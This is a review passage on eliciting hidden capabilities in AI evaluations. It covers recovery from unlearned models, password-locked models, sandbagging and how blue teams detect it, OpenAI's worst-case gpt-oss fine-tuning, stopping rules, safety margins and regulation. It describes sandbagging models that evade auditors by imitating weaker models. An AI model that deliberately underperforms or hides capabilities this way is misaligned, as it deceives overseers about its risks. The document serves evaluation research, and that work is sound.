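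| Unlearning method | Sampling | Quantisation | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18.0% | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| NPO | 29.8% | 82.1% | 25.3% |
| Task vector | 15.9% | 66.4% | 16.9% |
| PALU | 51.8% | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| RMU | 32.1% | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| Attention shifting | 96.0% | 79.0% | 90.9% |

With gradient ascent, an evaluator who only sampled would have found less than a quarter of what quantisation recovered. The proposed explanation is that rounding erases the weight changes made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.53 to 0.54 and quantisation keeps only one decimal place, both values become 0.5. This would happen only with unlearning methods that change the weights very little. Across the three models, quantisation recovered more than sampling in eight of the nine cases using gradient ascent, NPO or task vectors, and in none of the nine using the other three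 methods.

On the larger Qwen3-32B, sampling recovered 90.8% after attention shifting, while the other two methods recovered nothing. It therefore makes sense to try several methods on each model and count the highest result. Questions should vary too, because Qian and colleagues found that indirect questions often had higher recovery rates than direct ones. For example, an unlearned model may fail to give a person's nationality but still name the continent of that person's country.

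### Models with a planted secret

With an unlearned model, nobody knows exactly how much knowledge is left to find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding a known capability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the hidden capability without the password. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover, so the success of any technique can be expressed as

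$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the technique has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, most of which imitated a 1-billion-parameter model when locked. The tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have restored an ability the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains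 much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

Poor demonstrations recovered less performance, however many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem would arise if a model knew more about a dangerous subject than anyone who could write the demonstrations.

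Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance on the other locked subjects, even when each had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject in which the model had never held back wasn't very effective. This matters for biology, where evaluators would prefer to train on harmless material. If a model answers ordinary biology questions well and holds back only on hazardous ones, fine-tuning it on ordinary biology may not restore its performance on the hazardous questions.

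Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, relying on a grader that could recognise correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and criticising code, but did worse on mathematics. The weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad at mathematics, so the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Even the 32,000 answers that one of the methods generated over 50 rounds of training don't help if none is correct.

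Passwords added by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to get past. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that learned to hide their ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though they still unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made a model harder to unlock by using circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activations as well as its answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden capability of both this model and an ordinary password-locked one. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's hidden capability. A test that relied on prompting might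 therefore have found the capability with multiple-choice questions but missed it with a programming task. Partial unlocking may be enough for a model to choose the right letter but not to write a working program.

Whether steering works turned out to depend on how evaluators do it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set one component of the activations to the value it takes when a model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. The figure can exceed 100% because a model may do slightly better than its honest reference. They also found that accuracy stays low until the component passes a threshold, so a push that is too weak changes nothing, and an evaluator who sees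 no gradual improvement might wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden capabilities.

### Detecting sandbagging

Password-locked models are a simplified version of sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its ability on a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag, or careless training could cause it. A future model might also sandbag on its own because it recognises the test and has a reason to appear weak.

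*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, some of which held back on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing would be expected to do. It missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, the team found the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

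The sandbagging models that fooled the blue team had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. Probes on the activations worked better than reading the answers, but the red team's distractions caused false alarms with the probes too. The final game had five models and one blue team, so the results don't give a reliable error rate for any method.

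Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But harmless models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task as a precaution. Training the model not to refuse was no substitute, and neither were demonstrations from tasks on which it wasn't sandbagging, which agrees with the earlier finding of Greenblatt and colleagues.

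Work from 2026 gives reasons to be careful with these successes. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a planted capability is trivial to bring out, success reflects how weakly it was hidden more than how well the technique works, and it builds models that better resist prompting and further training. Le and colleagues found that sandbagging caused by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left a different pattern of internal change in each case, so an evaluator who doesn't know the cause may look for the wrong pattern.

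Methods that compare a model's honest and dishonest behaviour need an example of honest behaviour. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes, an evaluator who had the password that unlocks the hidden capability could simply use it. The paper's method instead starts with a technique that recovers part of the capability, and uses the result as a stand-in for honest answers. If that technique recovers nothing, the method has no starting point.

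### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that anyone who downloads a model can modify it, so a rigorous test should cover the modifications that a malicious party could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data from the field and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, they trained one version not to refuse and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

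The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level, it scored one point higher on one internal test and lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on average across four external tests.

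In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model succeeded on simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues also tried more sampling, and estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They consider this feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but think it would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

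OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this fine-tuning, the model did not reach the High level in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The test supports this conclusion much more strongly than a test of the released model would have, since that model's refusals alone gave it a score of zero. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement in biology came from hidden knowledge rather than new learning, but this hardly matters for a model with public weights, because an attacker can use both.

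The result is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and incomplete, that their scaffolding was simple, and that further training on large amounts of text might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so their finding that it added little to what was already available is, if anything, cautious. But that finding concerns the models of summer 2025, and Wallace and colleagues note that a series of releases that each add little can still lead to a dangerous model.

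### A model that never read the material

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological text in the training data of gpt-oss. This had no visible effect, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities and no such reduction. A model can learn a fact from the half that remains, so halving the text is very different from removing a subject.

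For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the data and others after filtering out text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

These models provide a control that tests of unlearning usually lack, which is a model of the same design that never had the knowledge. To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options together, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Here the filtered models scored at about chance.

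They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on scientific papers from the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training could withstand. The effect of circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology. That text could hardly have taught the model about biological threats, so the knowledge must have been there already.

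Comparing how fast models learn can therefore help distinguish hidden knowledge from new knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, but a filtered model provides one. If it takes thousands of steps to learn a subject and a supposedly ignorant model of the same design takes a hundred, the second model probably had the knowledge already. The baseline wouldn't apply to much larger models, which may learn faster.

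Resistance to fine-tuning has its limits too. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker who could get that far could go further at little cost. In their view, good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that somebody gave it. When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A developer could honestly say that such a model doesn't know the material and still be wrong to say that it couldn't help someone who has the right documents. (If the documents are easy to find, though, the person could also read them without the model.)

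### If users never hold the weights

The main objection to fine-tuning in these tests is that it seems irrelevant for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Users can send prompts but can't change the weights, so they can't use a capability that appears only after fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger partly concede this, saying that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge completely and that making it hard enough to access may be sufficient.

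Some companies, however, let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service without handing over the weights. The developer can screen the training examples, but the safety argument then depends on the screening as well as on what the model knows. Someone may also steal the weights, or the company may later decide to publish them. A test limited to prompts would then become obsolete, and nobody could recall the copies. If the test included fine-tuning, at least part of the evidence would still apply.

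Fine-tuning is useful even if the weights stay secure, because evaluators don't know every prompt that users will try. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know which. Fine-tuning can reveal it without anyone finding that prompt. If the model still fails after training on good demonstrations, undiscovered prompts are less of a worry, though the result is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

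If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, the developer of a hosted service still needs to test it on facts left out of the fine-tuning examples. Failure on those facts would suggest that the model only learned from the examples. Success would show that the knowledge was already in the weights, though not that any prompt can elicit it. The developer could then still argue that users are unlikely to get the knowledge out, but not that the model lacks it.

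## When a developer may stop looking

An evaluator can always draw another thousand samples, raise the token budget or fine-tune on better examples, so no test result is enough by itself to end the search. A developer that publishes an inability claim therefore has to justify stopping where it did. Evaluators have proposed several justifications, each of which supports only part of the claim.

### Matching the strongest likely user

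One defence is that the search only has to outdo the likely attackers, a standard Barnett and Thiergart accept for misuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as replacing untrusted users with a "bounding adversary", a team of testers at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

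This turns an open-ended question about the model into a comparison of people and resources. AISI compares malicious users by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computation they can afford. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add access, because a developer can let its testers fine-tune the model while the public gets only a monitored service. Each of these corresponds to a part of the test:

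| What the user has | What the test has to match or exceed |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Prompts, tools and scaffolding |
| Knowledge of the subject | Experts who write prompts and recognise right answers |
| Money and computation | Number of samples and token budget |
| Access | Decoding settings, fine-tuning and model versions |

The testers have to match the combined effort of all the likely attackers. A thousand mediocre users will try more wordings of a prompt than one expert, and one of those wordings may work far better than the rest.

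METR's guidelines set a similar target, the capabilities that somebody could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work. The evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, a second team then tests this declaration by trying to do better, although a team with the same training and tools may overlook the same things.

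The defence fails for a model with public weights, because anyone can keep working on it with methods invented after its release. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars and the training methods of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the methods of 2028.

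Redwood Research replies that when outside researchers publish a better technique, the testers of a hosted model can read about it as soon as terrorists can, and repeat the test. If the model proves more dangerous than the first test showed, the developer can restrict the service. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the test, but it can't withdraw the copies.

Even for a hosted model, a skilled team's results limit only what people can get out of the model through their own efforts. If the model holds back during tests but not with ordinary users, comparing the team's skill with the users' is not enough. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, which evaluators can address by fine-tuning the model on some dangerous tasks and testing it on others. But if they split ten tasks at random into two halves and the model holds back on only one task, that task has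 an even chance of being in the test half, where the training may never affect the model's performance on it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero on how well their policies justify their elicitation methods, including whether those methods match realistic attackers. The scores rate what the companies promise in these policies, which may differ from what they do.

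### When more effort stops helping

A developer may also argue that the results stopped improving as it increased its effort. If ten times as many samples bring out nothing new, another tenfold increase may not seem worthwhile. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about who the attackers are, and anyone can check the curve of results against effort.

METR has a practical stopping rule for agents. The evaluators work on a set of practice tasks, repeatedly fixing the most important causes of failure. They may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five biggest and new types keep appearing. The second condition limits the work more than it shows that the work is complete, since a sixth fix might help as much as the fifth.

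A flat curve may also come from the set-up, as it did when models on HealthBench repeated themselves long before they ran out of tokens. An agent may also give up too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents that exploit software flaws in long runs and sometimes restart from a summary of their own work. In some summaries, the agent wrote that a particular capability was impossible to achieve. It later achieved that capability in 10.6% of such cases with a DeepSeek model and 13.7% with a MiMo model, 61 cases in all.

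Runs in which the agent never called the goal impossible succeeded about twice as often as runs in which it did, so the judgment was somewhat informative. The comparison somewhat favours the runs without that judgment, because it counts their successes at any point, including before the first summary. But an evaluator who stopped each run when the agent called the goal impossible would have recorded 61 false failures.

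A developer could reasonably treat a plateau as a reason to stop only if it persists after a change of method, such as fine-tuning, other prompts or other tools. Quantisation recovered far more knowledge from some unlearned models than sampling did, so even a flat sampling curve can be misleading.

An evaluator with two independent teams can use a method from ecology for counting animals to estimate how much both teams have missed. Suppose one team gets correct answers to 20 questions and the other to 15, and 12 questions are on both lists. If every answerable question is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23, so about two remain. If only five questions were on both lists, the teams would have found 30 of an estimated 60. In practice, both teams find the easy questions first, which makes the estimate too low. If neither team finds anything,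 the method gives no estimate.

### A margin for later improvements

Because methods improve after a test, a developer can require the model to fall short of the danger level by some margin. For the size of such improvements, evaluators often use the figure that AISI cites, 5 to 20 times more training computation. It apparently goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as

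$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A technique's gain is $C'/C$, where $C$ is the computation used to train a model and $C'$ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. In one mathematics test, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the one it rated highest. This let a model with 6 billion parameters outperform one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

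Davidson and colleagues found gains of more than 5 times for most of the techniques they reviewed, and more than 20 times for many. The phrase "5 to 20 times" therefore makes their results sound more precise and reassuring than they are, because 20 was not an upper limit. Repeated sampling alone could exceed it. On coding problems, a small model given a million samples did better than a model trained with about 100 times as much computation but given only 1,000 samples. Fine-tuning, when a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

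The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the benchmarks in the papers they relied on may have been chosen because the new technique did well on them. A huge gain can simply mean that further training barely helps on that benchmark. Many techniques improve performance in just one field, and the gains from several techniques probably don't multiply.

The estimate also predates models trained to reason at length. MIRI more recently estimated that about 25 times as much computation at run time makes up for a tenfold difference in training, but this doesn't update the older range, which also covers tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

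To use the range, a developer has to turn it into a margin on a test score. Suppose scores rise by 15 points with each tenfold increase in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold one and a twentyfold increase about 1.3, so the margin is roughly 10 to 20 points. If the danger level is 60%, a model that scores 45% would pass with the smaller margin and fail with the larger.

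The range comes from comparing enhanced models with plain ones. A test that already uses good prompts, tools and repeated sampling has captured part of the gain, so the margin only has to cover the rest. Nobody knows how large the remaining gain is, because it depends on techniques that don't exist yet.

Developers can also build the margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Such a margin works poorly if success comes suddenly. On a long agent task, a model may score zero with 10 million tokens and high with 50 million, so a lower pass mark would give no warning at the smaller budget. Scoring the steps completed along the way helps if the early steps are a fair guide to the later ones.

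Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple theory of how large a margin should be. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's level. Let $y$ be the model's true level and $r$ the sensitivity of the tests, meaning how densely effective tests cover the scale. If $r$ is constant, the chance that the tests show the model to have reached an alarm level $a$ below $y$ is

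$$1 - e^{-r(y-a)}.$$

When the model has only just reached $a$, this chance is zero. It reaches 95% when the model is about $3/r$ above $a$. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of an alarm before a model becomes dangerous should therefore set the alarm level $3/r$ below the danger level, a margin that shrinks as tests become denser.

The formula doesn't give an actual number, because $r$ is hard to measure and real dangers don't lie on one scale, but it shows that better tests and wider margins can substitute for each other. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump doesn't go unnoticed for long.

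### When to test again

A margin wears away as methods improve. If it covers a compute-equivalent gain of $m$, and better methods multiply the gain by $g$ each year, it lasts

$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

A margin of 5 would last about 18 months if methods improved threefold a year, and about eight months if they improved tenfold. Davidson and colleagues list the actual rate as a question for future research, so a developer has to guess the rate and test again well before the margin runs out.

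Few companies had committed to a schedule for repeating their tests when Stelling and colleagues read their policies. Microsoft promised to repeat its tests at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a Korean internet company, promised to repeat them every three months, or earlier if performance increased sixfold. Only Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in computation. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this point. Companies revise these policies, so the commitments may have changed since.

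Some events should prompt a new test even if none is scheduled. These include a published technique that works much better than those in the old test, a new service that lets customers fine-tune the model, and new tools for the model to use. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer needs a margin large enough to last as long as people may use the model.

### Testing the testers

A developer can check how good its evaluators are by giving them a model with a known hidden capability and seeing whether they find it. METR recommends using a password-locked model for this. It also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is as expected.

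A search for sandbagging models can miss even poorly disguised ones. In a study led by AISI, Taylor and colleagues had a blue team look for such models. Before the main game, they held a practice round with five simple models that the red team had made little effort to disguise. The blue team had 40 person-hours and missed one of the two sandbagging models.

The study also had a sensible rule for what counts as a hidden capability. The password had to raise the model's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, and the increase had to be statistically significant. The password also couldn't contain any hint about how to solve the task. Without such a rule, the evaluators might fail to find a capability because it wasn't there.

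Finding every hidden capability is weak evidence of a high success rate when there are few to find. If a team finds all $m$ of them, the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is $0.05^{1/m}$, which is 55% for five capabilities and 74% for ten. To support a claim that it finds at least 95% of such capabilities, the team would have to find 59 out of 59.

The weak point is the phrase "such capabilities". Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they developed in training. Redwood Research gives another reason fine-tuning might recover less in a real case. Training on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, but the model may perform better using its own methods. On one set of research tasks, for instance, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants.

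Testing a team on a model with a deliberately hidden capability tells a developer more when the team fails to find it. A team that misses the capability has little basis for saying that another model has none. Finding it shows only that the team's methods work against one kind of hiding, though a developer can strengthen that result by having outsiders hide several capabilities in different ways.

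### Stating every assumption

Each of these defences depends on assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list and justify them for outside experts to review. For a model that already exists, they name three: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that the elicitation was adequate.

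The second assumption is stricter than it sounds, because a failed test rules out a danger only if the model would pass the test if it could do the dangerous thing. If a model fails questions on laboratory theory but could still guide someone through the work by another route, its low score doesn't show that it is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the third assumption for misuse by people. They see no current way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit.

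Writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and a long list of assumptions may even make a weak test look rigorous. Barnett and Thiergart would address this by having outside experts judge the developer's justifications and letting regulators halt development if these are inadequate. A developer could still run tests whose assumptions it can't justify, but it couldn't use the results to argue that the model is safe.

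Taken literally, this would stop a lot of work, because Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. A milder version would let the developer go ahead but limit its claim to the tests it ran. Publishing a detailed account of what the testers tried could also give attackers ideas, and Barnett and Thiergart accept this as a reason to keep some parts from the public.

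METR describes a smaller step that needs no new regulation. An outsider reads the records of the runs counted as failures and checks that each has an explanation and that the evaluators handled it according to the rules. This would catch a developer that counted a software bug as inability, though it wouldn't reveal every missed capability.

### What a serious test costs

How much effort a developer can reasonably be expected to make also depends on what the testing costs. To claim that a user with 1,000 attempts at a question has less than an even chance of getting the answer, a developer needs about 4,300 clean answers per question. For 300 questions at 1,000 tokens per answer, that comes to 1.29 billion tokens, which cost $25,800 at $20 per million output tokens.

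Grading and expert time add to the cost. The estimates below assume that an automatic grader wrongly flags 0.1% of answers and that experts cost $150 an hour. The price per question is roughly what each WMDP question cost to write.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 1.29 billion tokens at $20 per million | $25,800 |
| Automatic grading | 1,500 tokens read per answer at $5 per million, 50 written at $20 | about $11,000 |
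| Expert review of flagged answers | 1,290 false alarms, five minutes each | about $16,100 |
| Checking the grader | 500 correct answers in new wordings, ten minutes each | $12,500 |
| Writing the questions | 300 at $50 each | $15,000 |
| Total | | about $80,000 |

More than half of the total cost is for human labor, and this amount depends heavily on the quality of the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the answers, the experts would have to read 12,900 answers, at a cost of about $161,000. Free-text questions on sensitive subjects would probably also cost more than $50 each.

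Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. The whole test would cost less than 0.2% of that, so a company that trains such models should be able to afford a few thousand samples per question.

However, stronger claims soon become expensive. For the claim to hold for all 300 questions at once with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 12,600 answers per question, which cost about $75,000 in total. Reducing the limit for each question from 50% to 1% takes 298,000 answers per question and costs nearly $1.8 million. These costs cover one model version and one choice of decoding settings, without fine-tuning.

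The same approach is too expensive for long agent tasks. On AISI's hardened network, a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 4,300 runs would cost more than $700,000 for a single task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reports that a single attempt cost about $1,000 for an agent to publish a phone app and $20,000 for agents to write a compiler. An evaluator may be able to afford ten such runs. If all ten fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%. For agents, the developer therefore has to rely more on larger token budgets, partial scores and a wide margin.

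### The case against maximal elicitation

The opposing argument is that a search designed to find the best possible result makes models look more dangerous than they are. An evaluator with expert prompts, thousands of samples and a perfect grader may get an answer that no real user would obtain or recognise as correct. Fine-tuning may teach the model some of the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Overstating the danger may also lead a developer to withhold a useful model from biologists and doctors, and if every new model triggers a warning, people will start to ignore the warnings.

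*Open-World Evaluations* favours looking for the best that a model can do, but it also recommends reporting how success depends on effort, measured for instance in dollars or attempts. It recommends this because, when the chance of success is low, one success shows that something is possible but is little guide to a typical attempt. For dangerous knowledge, such reporting would let readers see whether an answer appeared once in three tries or once in 30,000.

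The best evidence that test scores can overstate practical danger is a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models, and the other could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled a complex biological workflow.

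Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). More of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all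 the tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' weak elicitation may also explain some of the lack of benefit. They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But heavier users didn't do better at growing cells, so more of the same use might not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate the value of AI models to untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

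The trial doesn't establish what skilled users could do or how much newer models would help. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and by 2026 Anthropic judged that its own model could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. Unlike a real attacker, the participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

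A trial of this kind can support a claim about how much a model helps novices. It is poor evidence that the model lacks knowledge, because novices may fail to use knowledge the model has. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, yet many still failed at it. On a task involving DNA sequence analysis, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Only these errors point to a limit of the model, and even there a more skilled user might have obtained a better answer.

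## What rules require and what developers report

Developers decide for themselves when they have searched hard enough, but in the European Union a regulator can now challenge that decision. The EU's AI Act of June 2024 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not specify a number of samples, a token budget or any other measure of effort.

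### The European Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The methods it lists include more computation at run time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Testers must at least match what malicious users could realistically do and the conditions in which people will use the model. A company that only hosts its model could therefore argue that it need not fine-tune the model for its tests, because its users can't.

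The chapter also requires evaluation teams to have enough time, staff and computing power, and suitable access to the model, which may include its internal activations and a version with few safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Because "enough" and "suitable" leave a lot to judgment, a company could comply by sampling ten answers per question or ten thousand, provided it can defend the number.

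Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every provider, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to test matters most for elicitation, because the Commission could repeat a developer's search with more samples or a larger token budget. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with test results and examples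 of the model's answers, though the public may see only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, affects what developers publish more than how they test. When they release a new frontier model, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that its compliance framework covers this law and the European Code.

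### Three company frameworks

The companies' policies are more detailed on some points. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers aim to measure the full capability that the attackers in its threat scenarios could extract. They are to use the strongest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, as it did with gpt-oss, the framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

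The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the clearest margin. Its tests have alert thresholds set below the level the company considers critical, which leaves a buffer for progress before the next round of testing. Testers equip the model with scaffolding and other aids so that the results cover the systems people are likely to build with it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils approve the response.

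Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in effect since February 2026. Anthropic says it tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The evidence comes from automated tests, expert red teaming, outside assessments and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic may skip the most laborious of these for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. It may also go into less detail about whether a model has reached a danger level if the safeguards for that level are already in place.

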